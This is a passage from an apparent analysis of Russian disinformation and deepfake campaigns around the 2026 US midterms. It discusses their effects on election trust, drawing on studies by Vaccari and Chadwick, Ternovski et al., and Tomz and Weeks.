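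Written messages still had an effect, as did the AI-assisted DC Weekly articles when researchers showed them to readers. So the clips could probably have influenced some viewers, but multiplying the 2025 results by a view count on X wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many. Those results are more relevant to chatbots that repeat Russian falsehoods to people who ask about a candidate, as some did with the Talarico story. Even then, the experiments tested deliberate persuasion rather than the repetition of an error.

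### Trust in elections

A Russian operation could make Americans less willing to accept the election result even if it didn't change any votes. Candidates' vote totals would not show this kind of damage, such as that from the messages about voting machines.

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants were more likely to feel uncertain about the video than to be fooled by it, but the uncertain ones then trusted news on social media less. A fake with CNN's logo might therefore reduce trust in CNN even among viewers who suspect that the clip is false. However, most of Matryoshka's clips probably did not reach voters.

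Any loss of trust after the midterms will be difficult to measure. Supporters of the losing side usually become less confident that officials counted the votes properly, and supporters of the winners become more confident. If Republicans lose on 3 November, a fall in their confidence would be normal even without Russian involvement. President Trump, whose statements reach far more people than a bot on X, has also questioned the system. Matishak notes that he has warned that foreigners could tamper with elections and has sent federal agents to examine state voter rolls.

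Warning voters about deepfakes can also do harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow described two survey experiments in which they told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help people identify the fakes, but it made them more likely to dismiss real videos as false. General warnings about Russian videos in 2026 could have had the same effect, which would benefit politicians caught on camera doing something wrong.

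How people react to news of foreign interference also depends on whom it helps. In experiments reported in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) found that Americans were more likely to lose faith in democracy when a foreign power sided with the opposing party than when it helped their own. Warner's statement that Russia was "going after Democrats" may therefore have worried Democrats more than Republicans. The Democrats' victory probably limited their loss of faith, because few people blame a foreign power for the result when their own party wins.

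Eady and colleagues suggested that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which fed doubts about whether Trump's victory was legitimate. Reports that count every view as a voter risk having the same effect in 2026, because they spread view counts that the operators may have bought. Journalists can also warn about a smear without publicising it. Bond told NPR listeners that an invented accusation about a Senate candidate was circulating and explained how bots and influencers had spread it, without naming Talarico or saying what the accusation was.
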